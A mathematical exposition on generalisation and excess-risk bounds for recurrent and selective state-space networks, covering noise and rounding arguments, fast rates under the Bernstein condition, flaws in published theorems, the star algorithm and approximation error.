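Selective state-space models such as Mamba compute part of the recurrence from the input, much as a gated network does. *Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (Huang, Zuev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Honarpisheh and colleagues proved a length-independent bound for these models in 2025, again under a stability condition on the state matrix.

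A bound may not need a fixed rate of forgetting to be independent of sequence length. In one cell of a selective state space model, the new state is a weighted average, $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,e_t$, where $e_t$ depends on the input and $a_t$ depends on a step size that the model also computes from the input. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models at Every Sequence Length* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) compares two runs whose step sizes differ by at most a factor $e^r$ and whose $e_t$ differ by at most $\eta$. If the $e_t$ and the common starting state are at most $M$ in size, the states never differ by more than $\eta + 2M(e^r - 1)$, even if $a_t$ comes arbitrarily close to 1. With $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and a 1% difference in step size, the bound is 0.02. It holds at every length because the error added at each step is proportional to $1 - a_t$, the share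 of the old difference that the step removes.

The theorem is about changes of input, but its conditions involve only the step sizes and the $e_t$, so the same limit applies to a change of weights that moves these by a limited amount. The theorem could therefore be used in a covering argument. Humphries and Midgley do not derive a generalisation bound, and for whole trained blocks their limits are more than five orders of magnitude above the largest changes they were able to produce.

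Another family of models replaces the recurrence with a second-order differential equation, like the one for a mass on a spring, but with small neural networks in place of the physical forces. Huang and colleagues prove that the estimation error of these neural oscillators grows polynomially with the duration and with the size of the networks, so longer sequences require more data, but not exponentially more. In their experiment on a simulated structure shaken by earthquakes, the error followed the predicted power laws in sample size and duration. Limiting the norms of the networks also helped when training data were scarce.

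### Noise and rounding

All the constructions that defeat the bounds read digits far beyond the decimal point. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, or 26 in base 4, so the five-unit network above runs out of labels after about 26 steps at that precision. Anything that erases the low-order digits should therefore remove the dependence on length without any limit on $\beta$.

In the oldest case, from the paper by Koiran and Sontag, the hidden units and inputs are all 0 or 1, and the VC dimension is at most of order $p\,d_h + p\log p$ at any sequence length. One step of the network is then a table with $2^{d_h+1}$ entries, one for each combination of state and input. Two networks with the same table, starting state and output rule agree on every sequence, whatever its length.

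Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani get a similar effect from noise. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to the output of every neuron at every step, and use the network's average output over the noise as its prediction. The number of sequences needed for an excess risk of $\epsilon$ relative to the best such network is then of order $p\log(t/\tau)/\epsilon^2$, up to further logarithms, and this holds for weights of any size. For 10,000 steps and $\tau = 10^{-6}$, $\log(t/\tau)$ is about 23, whereas the corresponding factor without noise is 10,000.

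The logarithm comes from measuring distance differently. With noise, the state after a step is a probability distribution, and the total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. This distance cannot grow when both distributions go through the same further steps. If two networks differ by at most $\epsilon/t$ in a single step, whatever the incoming state, they differ by at most $\epsilon$ after $t$ steps. Errors add instead of multiplying, so a cover of the single step only has to be $t$ times finer, and the logarithm of its size grows by about $p\log t$.

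Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that logarithmic growth is realistic even for ordinary networks, because $\tau$ can be smaller than the computer's rounding error, which makes the noisy and noiseless networks effectively the same. This argument fails when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 2.68$, a disturbance of $10^{-16}$ can grow to size 1 in 38 steps, so the average over the noise may differ substantially from the noiseless network. The guarantee applies to the noisy network, whose training error may be higher.

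Rounding gives a simpler argument that needs no noise. The 7,936 weights of the running example, stored with 32 bits each, have $2^{253{,}952}$ possible settings, so the program that runs the network can compute at most that many functions, rounding errors included. By Massart's lemma, 1.4 million sequences are enough to reduce the complexity term to 1 for any length and any $\beta$. That is slightly more than the volume count requires for 40 steps, and far less than the 67 million it requires for 10,000 steps at $\beta = 1.1$. The same count limits the VC dimension to 253,952. The bound is weak, but it shows that the growth with length must eventually stop for networks stored at finite precision.

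Noise also limits memory differently from stability. A stable network, with $\beta < 1$, forgets its early inputs, but a unit in a noisy network can still hold one bit for a very long time. For example, noise of 0.01 will almost never push the earlier tanh unit with recurrent weight 2 from 0.96 to −0.96 or back. However, noise prevents one unit from storing many bits.

### What a stable network forgets

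Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, measures the excess risk this forgetting causes in a forecasting task, where excess risk is the extra mean squared error compared with the best forecast by any function. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the best forecast gives the input $j$ steps back a weight proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. These weights decay much more slowly than an exponential.

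If each step of a nonlinear recurrent network shrinks differences in the state by at least a factor $\beta < 1$, the weight it effectively gives to the input $j$ steps back is at most a constant times $\beta^{j-1}$. Set the constants to 1 and take $\alpha = 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.9$ the network cannot give enough weight to inputs more than about 60 steps old, and with $\beta = 0.99$ the limit is about 1,030 steps. The missing weight leaves an error that no choice of parameters can remove. For $\beta$ close to 1, Song shows that the excess risk is at least of order

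$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\log(e/\delta)}\right)^{2\alpha-1}, \qquad \delta = -\log\beta \approx 1 - \beta .$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the error of a forecast that uses only the last $1/\delta$ inputs. A stable network's window is about that long, and widening it requires moving $\beta$ towards 1, which is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy.

Width is a much smaller obstacle. For a linear recurrence with no fixed limit on $\beta$, Song proves that the smallest achievable excess risk for this kind of target falls as $e^{-c\sqrt{d_h}}$, with upper and lower bounds that match up to the value of $c$. A few units with different decay rates approximate a power law well, provided some of them decay very slowly. Reducing the excess risk from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ takes about four times as many units.

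In Song's experiments, a linear state-space model with a fixed limit on $\beta$ left 1.1% of the variance of a power-law target unexplained at the largest width. It left 0.0007% for an exponential target that faded at the rate of the limit, but 4.5% for a slower exponential, where extra width did not help. How slowly the target fades compared with the network therefore matters more than the exact shape of the decay. Raising the limit towards 1 kept improving the linear model, but a gated network stopped improving partway, in line with the warning that $\beta$ near 1 is not sufficient.

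The effect on the generalisation bounds depends on where $\beta$ enters them. For $\alpha = 1.5$, cutting the smallest possible error by a factor of 100 means bringing $\beta$ about ten times closer to 1, ignoring logarithms. In the volume count, this multiplies $b_t$ by up to 100, but $b_t$ appears only inside a logarithm, so the required number of sequences rises by about a third. In the bound of Rácz and colleagues, the $\ell_1$ norm is a multiplicative factor and can become ten times as large, which raises the required number of sequences a hundredfold for a single block.

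## From complexity to excess risk

The bounds so far limit the generalisation gap. To bound excess risk, we also need to know how close training came to minimising the empirical risk. Unless stated otherwise, excess risk is relative to the best network in the class.

Write $f^*$ for the network with the lowest risk in the class and $\hat f$ for the trained network. The optimisation error $\Delta$ is the amount by which the empirical risk of $\hat f$ exceeds the lowest empirical risk in the class. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

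$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(f^*)\big] + \big[\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)\big].$$

The lecture chapter *Generalization* (2024) calls the three brackets generalisation, optimisation and concentration. The optimisation bracket is at most $\Delta$, because $f^*$ cannot have a lower empirical risk than the minimum. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap over the class, so

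$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \le 2 \sup_{f} \big|R(f) - \hat R(f)\big| + \Delta .$$

The network in the earlier example errs on 5% of its training sequences and 12% of new ones, while the best network in its class errs on 9% of new sequences. If that best network errs on 8.5% of the training sequences, the bracketed terms are 7, −3.5 and −0.5 percentage points, which add up to the excess risk of 3 points.

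The factor of 2 is wasteful. Since $f^*$ does not depend on the training set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the concentration bracket without any complexity term. For a loss between 0 and $C$, splitting $\delta$ equally between this step and the standard inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}) + 3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \Delta .$$

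If we use the volume cover and hold the norms and sequence length fixed, the right-hand side is of order $\sqrt{p \log n / n}$ plus $\Delta$. For the network with 7,936 weights and a million sequences, $\sqrt{p \log n / n}$ is 0.33, but the constants and the norms inside the logarithm raise the actual complexity term to about 1.

### Why excess risk can fall faster than the gap

Rademacher complexity cannot fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for any class with two networks whose losses differ, although excess risk sometimes does. Suppose we predict a normally distributed number with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 by a constant $a$, and measure the squared error. The risk is $1 + (a-\mu)^2$, so the excess risk is $(a-\mu)^2$. The constant with the lowest empirical risk is the sample average, whose expected excess risk is $1/n$, or 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. The gap between its risk and its empirical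 risk is typically about $\sqrt{2/n} = 0.014$, because the spread of the sample varies by that much. This variation shifts the empirical risk of all constants near $\mu$ almost equally, so it has little effect on which constant has the lowest empirical risk.

Training compares networks with one another, so only differences in loss matter. Suppose a network $f$ has excess risk 0.01 and there are $n = 10{,}000$ training sequences. The average loss of $f$ on the training set exceeds that of $f^*$ by 0.01 in expectation, so $f$ has the lower training loss only if chance reverses the sign of this difference. If the loss difference on a single sequence has standard deviation 0.5, its average has standard deviation 0.005, and a fluctuation of two standard deviations is enough. If the standard deviation on a single sequence is only 0.1, the fluctuation must be ten standard deviations.

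A faster rate is therefore possible if every network with nearly optimal risk also makes nearly the same predictions as $f^*$. The Bernstein condition expresses this as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X) - f^*(X)\|^2 \le A\,\big(R(f) - R(f^*)\big) \qquad \text{for every } f \text{ in the class.}$$

The constant predictor satisfies it with $A = 1$, since its squared distance from $\mu$ equals its excess risk.

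Let $L_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the output. A network with excess risk $e$ then has a loss difference with variance at most $L_\ell^2 A e$. Among $N$ networks, the largest fluctuation is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations, so training can choose a network with excess risk $e$ only if

$$e \lesssim L_\ell \sqrt{\frac{2Ae \log N}{n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e \lesssim \frac{2 L_\ell^2 A \log N}{n}.$$

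Because $e$ appears on both sides, solving for it squares the usual rate.

*Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures with Lipschitz loss* (Alquier, Cottet and Lecué, 2017) uses a more general condition, which raises the squared distance to a power $\kappa \ge 1$. The same calculation gives a rate of $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$. This is $1/n$ for $\kappa = 1$, $n^{-2/3}$ for $\kappa = 2$ and close to $1/\sqrt n$ for large $\kappa$.

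### Complexity in a ball around the best network

For an infinite class, local Rademacher complexity takes the place of $\log N$. At radius $r$, it is the complexity of the loss differences $\ell_f - \ell_{f^*}$ for networks whose root-mean-square distance from $f^*$ is at most $r$. These differences have a root-mean-square size of at most $u = L_\ell r$, so Dudley's integral needs to run only up to $u$. With the volume cover,

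$$\frac{12}{\sqrt n} \int_0^{u} \sqrt{p \log(1 + a/\epsilon)}\; d\epsilon \;\le\; 12\,u\, \sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(1 + \log(1 + a/u)\big)}{n}}, \qquad a = 6\Lambda L_\ell .$$

The proof is the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as for the global bound. Unless $r$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, the result is of order $r L_\ell \sqrt{p \log n / n}$, so the complexity shrinks in proportion to the radius. (The ball uses distances under the data distribution, whereas the integral uses distances on the sample. With high probability these agree up to constants at the radii that matter below.)

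Now suppose training finds the exact minimum and $\hat f$ lies at distance $r$ from $f^*$. The Bernstein condition puts its excess risk at $r^2/A$ or more. Its average loss on the training set is no higher than that of $f^*$, so the excess risk is at most the largest fluctuation within distance $r$. Up to constants,

$$\frac{r^2}{A} \le R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \lesssim r L_\ell \sqrt{\frac{p \log n}{n}} .$$

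Comparing the two ends gives $r \lesssim A L_\ell \sqrt{p \log n / n}$, and inserting this into the right-hand side gives

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \lesssim L_\ell^2\, A\, \frac{p \log n}{n} .$$

We cannot choose the ball in advance, because its radius $r$ depends on the training set. Peeling solves this problem by dividing the class into shells. Let $r_*$ be a radius such that fluctuations within distance $r$ are at most $r r_*/(8A)$ for every $r \ge r_*$. Shell $k$ contains the networks at distances between $2^{k-1} r_*$ and $2^k r_*$. Their excess risk is at least $4^{k-1} r_*^2/A$, while the fluctuations are at most $2^k r_*^2/(8A)$. The fluctuations are at most a quarter of the excess risk in the first shell, and this fraction halves with each further shell. No network in any shell can therefore fit the training set as well as $f^*$, so $\hat f$ lies within $r_*$.

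Each shell has its own probability of failure. McDiarmid's inequality would add a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ at every radius, and the fast rate would be lost. Talagrand's concentration inequality avoids this because it uses the variance, which is small near $f^*$. The failure probabilities then fall so quickly with $k$ that their sum is only slightly larger than the first probability.

The argument still holds if the optimisation error is below $3r_*^2/(4A)$, but this error adds to the final bound. The fast rate therefore requires training to reach an empirical risk within order $A p \log n/n$ of the lowest in the class.

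Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, avoid both balls and shells by building a penalty into the complexity itself. Their offset Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \sup_{g} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big[\varepsilon_i\, g(s_i) - c\, g(s_i)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is a difference between two functions and the constant $c > 0$ comes from the curvature of the loss. The quadratic term cancels the fluctuations of functions far from the best one. For $N$ functions the offset complexity is at most $\log N/(2cn)$. To see this, multiply the sum over $i$ by $2c$ and take the exponential. Since $\mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda \varepsilon v} \le e^{\lambda^2 v^2/2}$, the penalty exactly offsets the growth, and each function's exponential has expectation at most 1. The expected maximum of the $N$ sums is therefore at most $(\log N)/(2c)$, and dividing by $n$ gives the result.

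### The two rates in numbers

If we ignore constants and set $A = L_\ell = 1$, then $p = 7{,}936$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ give a slow order of 0.33 and a fast order of 0.11, the square of the slow order. The fast order is smaller only when $n$ exceeds $A^2 p \log n$. The table includes two larger values of $A$ that arise below for classification losses.

| $n$ | $\sqrt{p \log n/n}$ | $A\,p\log n/n$, $A = 1$ | $A = 30$ | $A = 148$ |
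|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.3 | 16 |
| $10^7$ | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| $10^8$ | 0.038 | 0.0015 | 0.044 | 0.22 |
| $10^9$ | 0.013 | 0.00016 | 0.0049 | 0.024 |

With a million sequences, the Bernstein condition helps only if $A$ is below 3. For $A = 30$ it starts to help at about 130 million sequences, and for $A = 148$ at about 4 billion. The fast order is also more sensitive to width, because it grows with $p$ while the slow order grows only with $\sqrt p$.

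### The estimation theorems of Cheng and colleagues

Cheng and colleagues give the only bound of this kind among the published recurrent bounds compared earlier. Their Theorem 3 concerns networks within distance $r$ of $f^*$ and states that, for any constants $C_0 > 1$ and $\alpha > 0$, the local Rademacher complexity of the outputs is at most

$$\frac{\Gamma\, r}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{3\sqrt3\, C_0}{\alpha}\; d\,\sqrt{\log(2d^2)}\;\, \rho B_x B_V B_W \max\{c_t,\, \rho B_U b_t\},$$

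where $d$ is the largest of the three widths.

Theorem 4 adds the Bernstein condition and assumes a Lipschitz loss and bounded outputs. For any $\theta$ with $L_\ell A \theta < 1$, it states that with high probability

$$\|\hat f - f^*\| \le \varphi, \qquad R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \le L_\ell\, \theta\, \varphi^2, \qquad \varphi = \frac{48\,\Gamma}{\theta \sqrt n} .$$

Taking $\theta$ just below $1/(L_\ell A)$ gives an excess risk of about $2{,}304\, L_\ell^2 A\, \Gamma^2/n$. The trained network need not be the exact minimiser, provided $\Delta$ is small compared with $\varphi^2$. The proof splits the class into shells, each with twice the radius of the one before, and applies Talagrand's inequality to each shell.

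The first difficulty is the constant $\alpha$ in the denominator of $\Gamma$. Dudley's integral stops at scale $\alpha$, but the proof omits the term proportional to $\alpha$ that accounts for the error from stopping there. Without that term, a larger $\alpha$ always gives a smaller bound. Since Theorem 3 allows any $\alpha$, letting it tend to infinity would show that the complexity is zero, which is false for any ball containing two different functions. Choosing $\alpha = 1/\sqrt n$, as in the proof of the paper's main theorem, makes $\Gamma^2$ grow in proportion to $n$, so the bound on excess risk no longer shrinks as $n$ increases.

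Restoring the missing term does not rescue the result. The sparsification count has the form $S^2/\epsilon^2$, where $S$ collects the norms and the number of weights. Minimising $4\alpha + (12S/\sqrt n)\log(r/\alpha)$ gives $\alpha = 3S/\sqrt n$ and a local complexity of

$$\frac{12\,S}{\sqrt n}\left(1 + \log\frac{r\sqrt n}{3S}\right).$$

This depends only logarithmically on the radius, so restricting the class to a ball barely helps, and the excess risk stays at order $1/\sqrt n$. Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, obtains the same rate, up to a logarithm, for general classes whose log covering number grows like $1/\epsilon^2$.

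The volume cover repairs this part because its local complexity is proportional to $r$. It replaces $\Gamma^2$ with $p \log n$, which gives the order $A\,p \log n/n$ derived above. It also improves the constants greatly. In the running example, with cross-entropy loss and $A = \alpha = 1$, the printed theorem requires about $2 \times 10^{17}$ sequences to bring the excess risk down to 1.

Theorem 3 also seems inconsistent with the $\log n/n$ rate that Cheng and colleagues report for the whole class. At a fixed radius and large $n$, the bound for the ball would exceed the bound for the class that contains it. The difference arises because the local proof uses the averaged form of Dudley's integral, which needs no conversion by $\sqrt n$.

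### The curvature of cross-entropy

Everything now depends on whether the Bernstein condition holds, and with what $A$. Cheng and colleagues argue that it holds for cross-entropy because of the curvature of the loss. The softmax function turns the outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$, called logits, into probabilities $q_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits is

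$$H = \mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^\top .$$

They set $A = 2/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, and assume that it is positive. But it is always zero. Multiplying $H$ by the all-ones vector gives $q - q \sum_k q_k = 0$, since probabilities add up to 1. With two classes,

$$H = q_1 q_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalue 0 along $(1,1)$ and $2q_1q_2$ along $(1,-1)$.

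The zero means that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Adding one fixed row vector to every row of $V$ shifts a recurrent network's logits in this way. If the norm limits allow this change, the class contains a second network with the same risk as $f^*$ at a positive distance from it, so no finite $A$ satisfies the condition.

Centring the logits, by subtracting their mean over the classes, removes this ambiguity without affecting any prediction. For a vector $v$ whose entries sum to zero, $v^\top H v$ is the variance of $v$ under the probabilities $q$. Hence

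$$v^\top H v = \sum_k q_k (v_k - \bar v)^2 \ge q_{\min} \|v\|^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_k q_k v_k .$$

If every centred logit lies between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, the smallest probability is at least $e^{-\omega}/(K e^{\omega})$. The remaining eigenvalues are therefore at least $e^{-2\omega}/K$, which gives

$$A = 2K e^{2\omega} .$$

For ten classes and $\omega = 1$, this is 148. For the two-class logistic loss with scores between $-b$ and $b$, Alquier and colleagues give $A = 4e^{2b}$, which is about 30 when $b = 1$.

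The logits of a recurrent network are at most $M_V$ times the norm of the hidden state, so $A$ grows exponentially with $M_V$. A tanh network of width 64 with $M_V = 1$ can have logits of up to 8, which with ten classes makes $A$ about $1.8 \times 10^8$. The fast rate would then overtake the slow one at about $10^{22}$ sequences. For a ReLU network with $\beta = 1$ and unit norms, the logits can reach 40 after 40 steps, which makes $A$ about $10^{36}$. Sequence length, which previously appeared inside the logarithm, therefore also enters the exponent through $\omega$.

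A better proof cannot, in general, remove this exponential dependence on the norm. When a network is very confident, the loss is nearly flat, so large changes in the logits barely alter the risk. Vijaykumar reports that Hazan, Koren and Levy proved in 2014 that logistic regression can have a fast rate without this dependence only if the training method may output a predictor from outside the class.

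The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so the Bernstein condition can't be derived from its curvature. Cheng and colleagues state that it satisfies the condition and cite Alquier and colleagues, whose result needs two further assumptions. First, the labels must not be too close to coin flips at any input. If no label probability lies between 45% and 55%, for example, the condition holds with $A = 20$. Alquier and colleagues' formula gives 5, which is too small. Where the probability is 55%, predicting −1 instead of 1 adds 0.2 to the risk, and the squared distance between the two predictions is 4, so $A$ must be at least 4/0.2 = 20. Second, the class must contain the best possible classifier, which takes only the values 1 and −1. Recurrent networks are continuous functions of their input, so they can match this classifier only if there is a gap between the two classes in the data.

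### Recurrent networks do not form a convex class

Centring the logits still leaves a gap in the proof. Cheng and colleagues use the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell_{f^*} \cdot (f(X) - f^*(X))\big] \ge 0,$$

where $\nabla \ell_{f^*}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. It means that the risk does not fall, to first order, when we move from $f^*$ in a straight line towards $f$. This is true if every point on the line belongs to the class, since $f^*$ is the best member. It is also true if $f^*$ is the best of all functions, since the gradient then averages to zero at every input. Alquier and colleagues, whose peeling argument Cheng and colleagues adapt, assume a convex class, one that contains the whole line between any two members.

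Recurrent networks of fixed width do not form a convex class. The average of two networks of width $d_h$ is a network of width $2d_h$, which usually has no equivalent of width $d_h$. With one hidden ReLU unit, a network can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but not their average $|x|/2$.

The fast rate fails in the following example. Every input in a sequence is zero except the last, which is 1 or −1. The hidden state is zero until the last step, so $U$ has no effect. The target is always 1, the loss is squared error, and the input and output weights are limited to between −1 and 1. A single ReLU unit responds to only one sign of the input. Its best choices are the positive unit, which outputs 1 for the input 1 and 0 for −1, and the negative unit, which does the reverse.

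If the input is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, the positive unit has risk $\tfrac12 - \tau$ and the negative unit has risk $\tfrac12 + \tau$. The squared distance between the units is 1 and the excess risk of the negative unit is $2\tau$, so the Bernstein condition requires $A \ge 1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0$, the condition fails for every $A$.

Training picks the unit that matches the more frequent sign. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.005$, the expected number of positive inputs is 5,050, with a standard deviation of 50. In about 16% of training sets, negative inputs are the majority and the excess risk is 0.01. The average excess risk is therefore 0.0016, or $0.16/\sqrt n$. Choosing $\tau = 1/(2\sqrt n)$ gives the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate at every sample size, so no bound of order $1/n$ can hold for all distributions, even for a class with one hidden unit and tiny norms. The same is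 true for cross-entropy. If the correct class is always the first and the norms limit the margin to 1, choosing the wrong unit gives an excess risk of 0.0038 instead of 0.01.

The difficulty is well known for finite classes, which are not convex. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports that empirical risk minimisation over $N$ functions misses the best achievable rate of $(\log N)/n$. Allowing all weighted averages of the functions makes the class convex, but minimising over them can still leave an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $N$ is about $\sqrt n$. For 1,000 functions and a million examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.001, compared with 0.000007 at the best achievable rate.

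### Recovering the fast rate

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the first-order condition holds without convexity when the model is well specified, meaning that the class contains the function with the lowest risk among all functions. For cross-entropy, the class must contain a recurrent network whose softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities at every input. The curvature argument then applies to centred logits, although the exponential constant remains. Approximation error measures how closely networks of a given size can approach this ideal.

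A misspecified class can also have a fast rate if one network is clearly best. In the single-unit example, $A$ is exactly $1/(2\tau)$, so $\tau = 0.25$ gives $A = 2$. However, $A$ depends on the unknown distribution, and norm limits alone do not bound it.

The ramp loss needs neither curvature nor convexity if some network in the class has zero risk, which means that it classifies practically every sequence correctly with margin $\gamma$. The peeling argument uses the Bernstein condition only to bound the size of loss differences. When $f^*$ has zero loss and all losses lie between 0 and 1,

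$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_f - \ell_{f^*})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_f^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell_f] = R(f) - R(f^*).$$

The excess risk is then of order $p \log n/n$ with $A = 1$. This favourable case does not cover noisy labels.

For general non-convex classes, the remedy is to change the training method. Audibert's star algorithm first finds the function $\hat g$ with the lowest empirical risk, then minimises the empirical risk again over all weighted averages of $\hat g$ and one other function in the class. In the single-unit example with $\tau = 0$, the second step puts weight close to one half on each unit. The average outputs about 0.5 for both inputs and has risk 0.25, half that of either unit, so its excess risk relative to the class is negative.

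Liang and colleagues show that, for squared loss, the output $\tilde f$ of the star algorithm satisfies

$$\hat R(f) - \hat R(\tilde f) \ge \frac{c}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(X_i) - \tilde f(X_i)\big)^2$$

for every $f$ in the class, with $c = 1/18$. In a convex class, ordinary empirical risk minimisation satisfies this with $c = 1$. The inequality leads directly to a bound by offset complexity. Vijaykumar improves the constant to $1/9$ and extends the result to other curved losses. The proof connects $f$ to $\tilde f$ by at most three straight segments along which the convex-class argument works. At least one of them covers a third of the distance, and squaring gives the ninth.

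For recurrent networks of width 64, the second step searches over pairs of networks. Each pair has 15,872 weights in total, plus one mixing weight. The volume count doubles. For squared loss with bounded outputs and targets, the excess risk is of order $p \log n / n$ for any distribution.

For cross-entropy, the algorithm should average the predicted probabilities instead of the logits. The loss is then the negative logarithm of a probability, which curves most where it changes fastest. Vijaykumar uses this property to replace the exponential constant with a multiple of the largest possible loss $m$. If $N(\epsilon)$ is the covering number of the losses of all such averages, the excess risk is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

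$$\epsilon + 144\,m\; \frac{2\log N(\epsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

when $m$ is at least 2. (The printed constant is 36, but the proof sketch applies Hoeffding's lemma with a factor of four missing.)

For the tanh network of width 64, $m$ is 13.6. With a cover at $\epsilon = 0.02$, this bound falls below the global one at roughly 20 billion sequences. That is far more than any realistic training set contains, though far fewer than the $10^{22}$ that the exponential constant implies.

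Both steps of the star algorithm assume exact minimisation. Vijaykumar leaves finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem even for logistic regression, where the first step is convex. For recurrent networks neither step is convex, so the optimisation error has to be analysed separately.

Classification offers another route, through assumptions about the labels instead of the loss. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, let $\eta(x)$ be the expected label at input $x$. A margin condition with exponent $q$ requires the probability that $|\eta(X)| \le u$ to be at most of order $u^q$, so that few inputs have nearly random labels. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, report an earlier result for feedforward networks trained with the hinge loss. Up to logarithms, their excess error relative to the best of all classifiers falls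 as

$$n^{-s(q+1)/(s(q+2)+d_x)},$$

where $s$ is the smoothness of $\eta$, roughly its number of bounded derivatives. With $s = 2$ and ten input coordinates, the exponent is 0.25 for $q = 1$ and 0.65 for $q = 10$, and it approaches 1 as $q$ grows.

Tepakbong and colleagues also prove rates faster than $1/n$ when $|\eta|$ stays above some fixed $\tau$ and $\eta$ is smooth enough. Any estimate of $\eta$ within $\tau$ of the truth has the right sign, so a moderately accurate network already classifies as well as possible. Their theorems cover feedforward networks trained by exact minimisation of a penalised squared loss. An extension to recurrent networks would have to treat the whole sequence as one input of dimension $t\,d_x$.

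## How large a network should be for a given amount of data

A wider or deeper class of networks contains better predictors, but training needs more data to find them. Choosing a size therefore means comparing the trained network $\hat f$ with the best predictor of any kind, and not only with the best network $f^*$ in its class. Let $f_0$ be the function with the lowest risk of all. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f_0) = \big[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\big] + \big[R(f^*) - R(f_0)\big].$$

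The first bracket is the estimation error, which grows with the network and shrinks as the amount of data grows. The second is the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows and does not depend on the data. From here on, excess risk means their sum. With squared loss and a single output, $f_0(X)$ is the average label for the sequence $X$, and the excess risk is the mean squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f_0$.

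In *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression*, Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024) bound both errors for stacked ReLU recurrent networks with biases. They derive both bounds from results for feedforward networks by converting recurrent networks into feedforward ones and vice versa.

### Converting between recurrent and feedforward networks

On sequences of length $t$, a recurrent network with $L$ layers of width $d_h$ computes the same function as a feedforward network of width $(2t-1)d_h$ and depth $tL$. Each feedforward layer computes one new hidden state, so $t$ steps in $L$ recurrent layers take $tL$ feedforward layers. Each layer also carries $t-1$ other states unchanged. Carrying a number $x$ through ReLU takes two units, because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The width is therefore $d_h$ units for the new state plus $2(t-1)d_h$ for the stored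 ones.

The opposite direction is harder. A feedforward network can give every time step its own weights in the first layer, whereas a recurrent layer applies the same matrix to all of them. Jiao and colleagues solve this by stacking running sums. Suppose $t = 2$ and the network needs $a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2$. The first layer keeps a running sum of $b_1 x$. The second keeps a running sum of the first layer's output plus $b_2 x$, and after two steps it holds

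$$(2b_1 + b_2)\,x_1 + (b_1 + b_2)\,x_2 .$$

Setting $b_1 = a_1 - a_2$ and $b_2 = 2a_2 - a_1$ gives the required weights. For longer sequences, the coefficients are binomial and form an invertible matrix, so $t$ layers of running sums can produce any weights. For inputs between 0 and 1, this construction turns a feedforward network of width $m$ and depth $L$ into a recurrent network of width $(d_x+1)m + 1$ and depth $2L + 2t$.

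The two classes have comparable sizes, as Jiao and colleagues conclude, only if $t$ stays fixed. The unrolled feedforward network does not share weights across steps, so it has about 1,800 times as many free weights as the recurrent one at $t = 10$, and 125,000 times as many at $t = 40$. The running sums also make the weights larger, because inverting the binomial matrix multiplies the original weights by factors of up to 22,252 at $t = 10$ and about $6 \times 10^{21}$ at $t = 40$, so a bound that multiplies weight norms together would be useless for such networks.

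### Approximating a smooth function

How well a network can approximate $f_0$ depends on the smoothness $s$ of $f_0$. For $s = 2$, $f_0$ has bounded first derivatives that change at a bounded rate. For $s = 1/2$, the values of $f_0$ at two inputs may differ by an amount proportional to the square root of the distance between them.

For whole numbers $I$ and $J$, Jiao and colleagues construct a recurrent network with width of order $J \log J$ and depth of order $I \log I$ whose output after $t$ steps differs from an $s$-smooth target by at most order

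$$(IJ)^{-2s/(d_x t)}$$

on every input sequence. Apart from logarithms, $IJ$ is width times depth. With one input coordinate, ten steps and $s = 2$, the exponent is $-0.4$, so halving the error takes a product 5.7 times as large.

One network can also approximate a different function of the past at each step. It runs a separate subnetwork for every step, along with a counter unit that increases by 1 at each step. For each subnetwork, three ReLU units turn the count into a signal that is 1 at that subnetwork's step and 0 at all others. Multiplying each subnetwork's output by its signal and adding the results gives the required function at each step. Functions for earlier steps are easier to approximate, since the error at step $j$ has $j$ in place of $t$ in the exponent.

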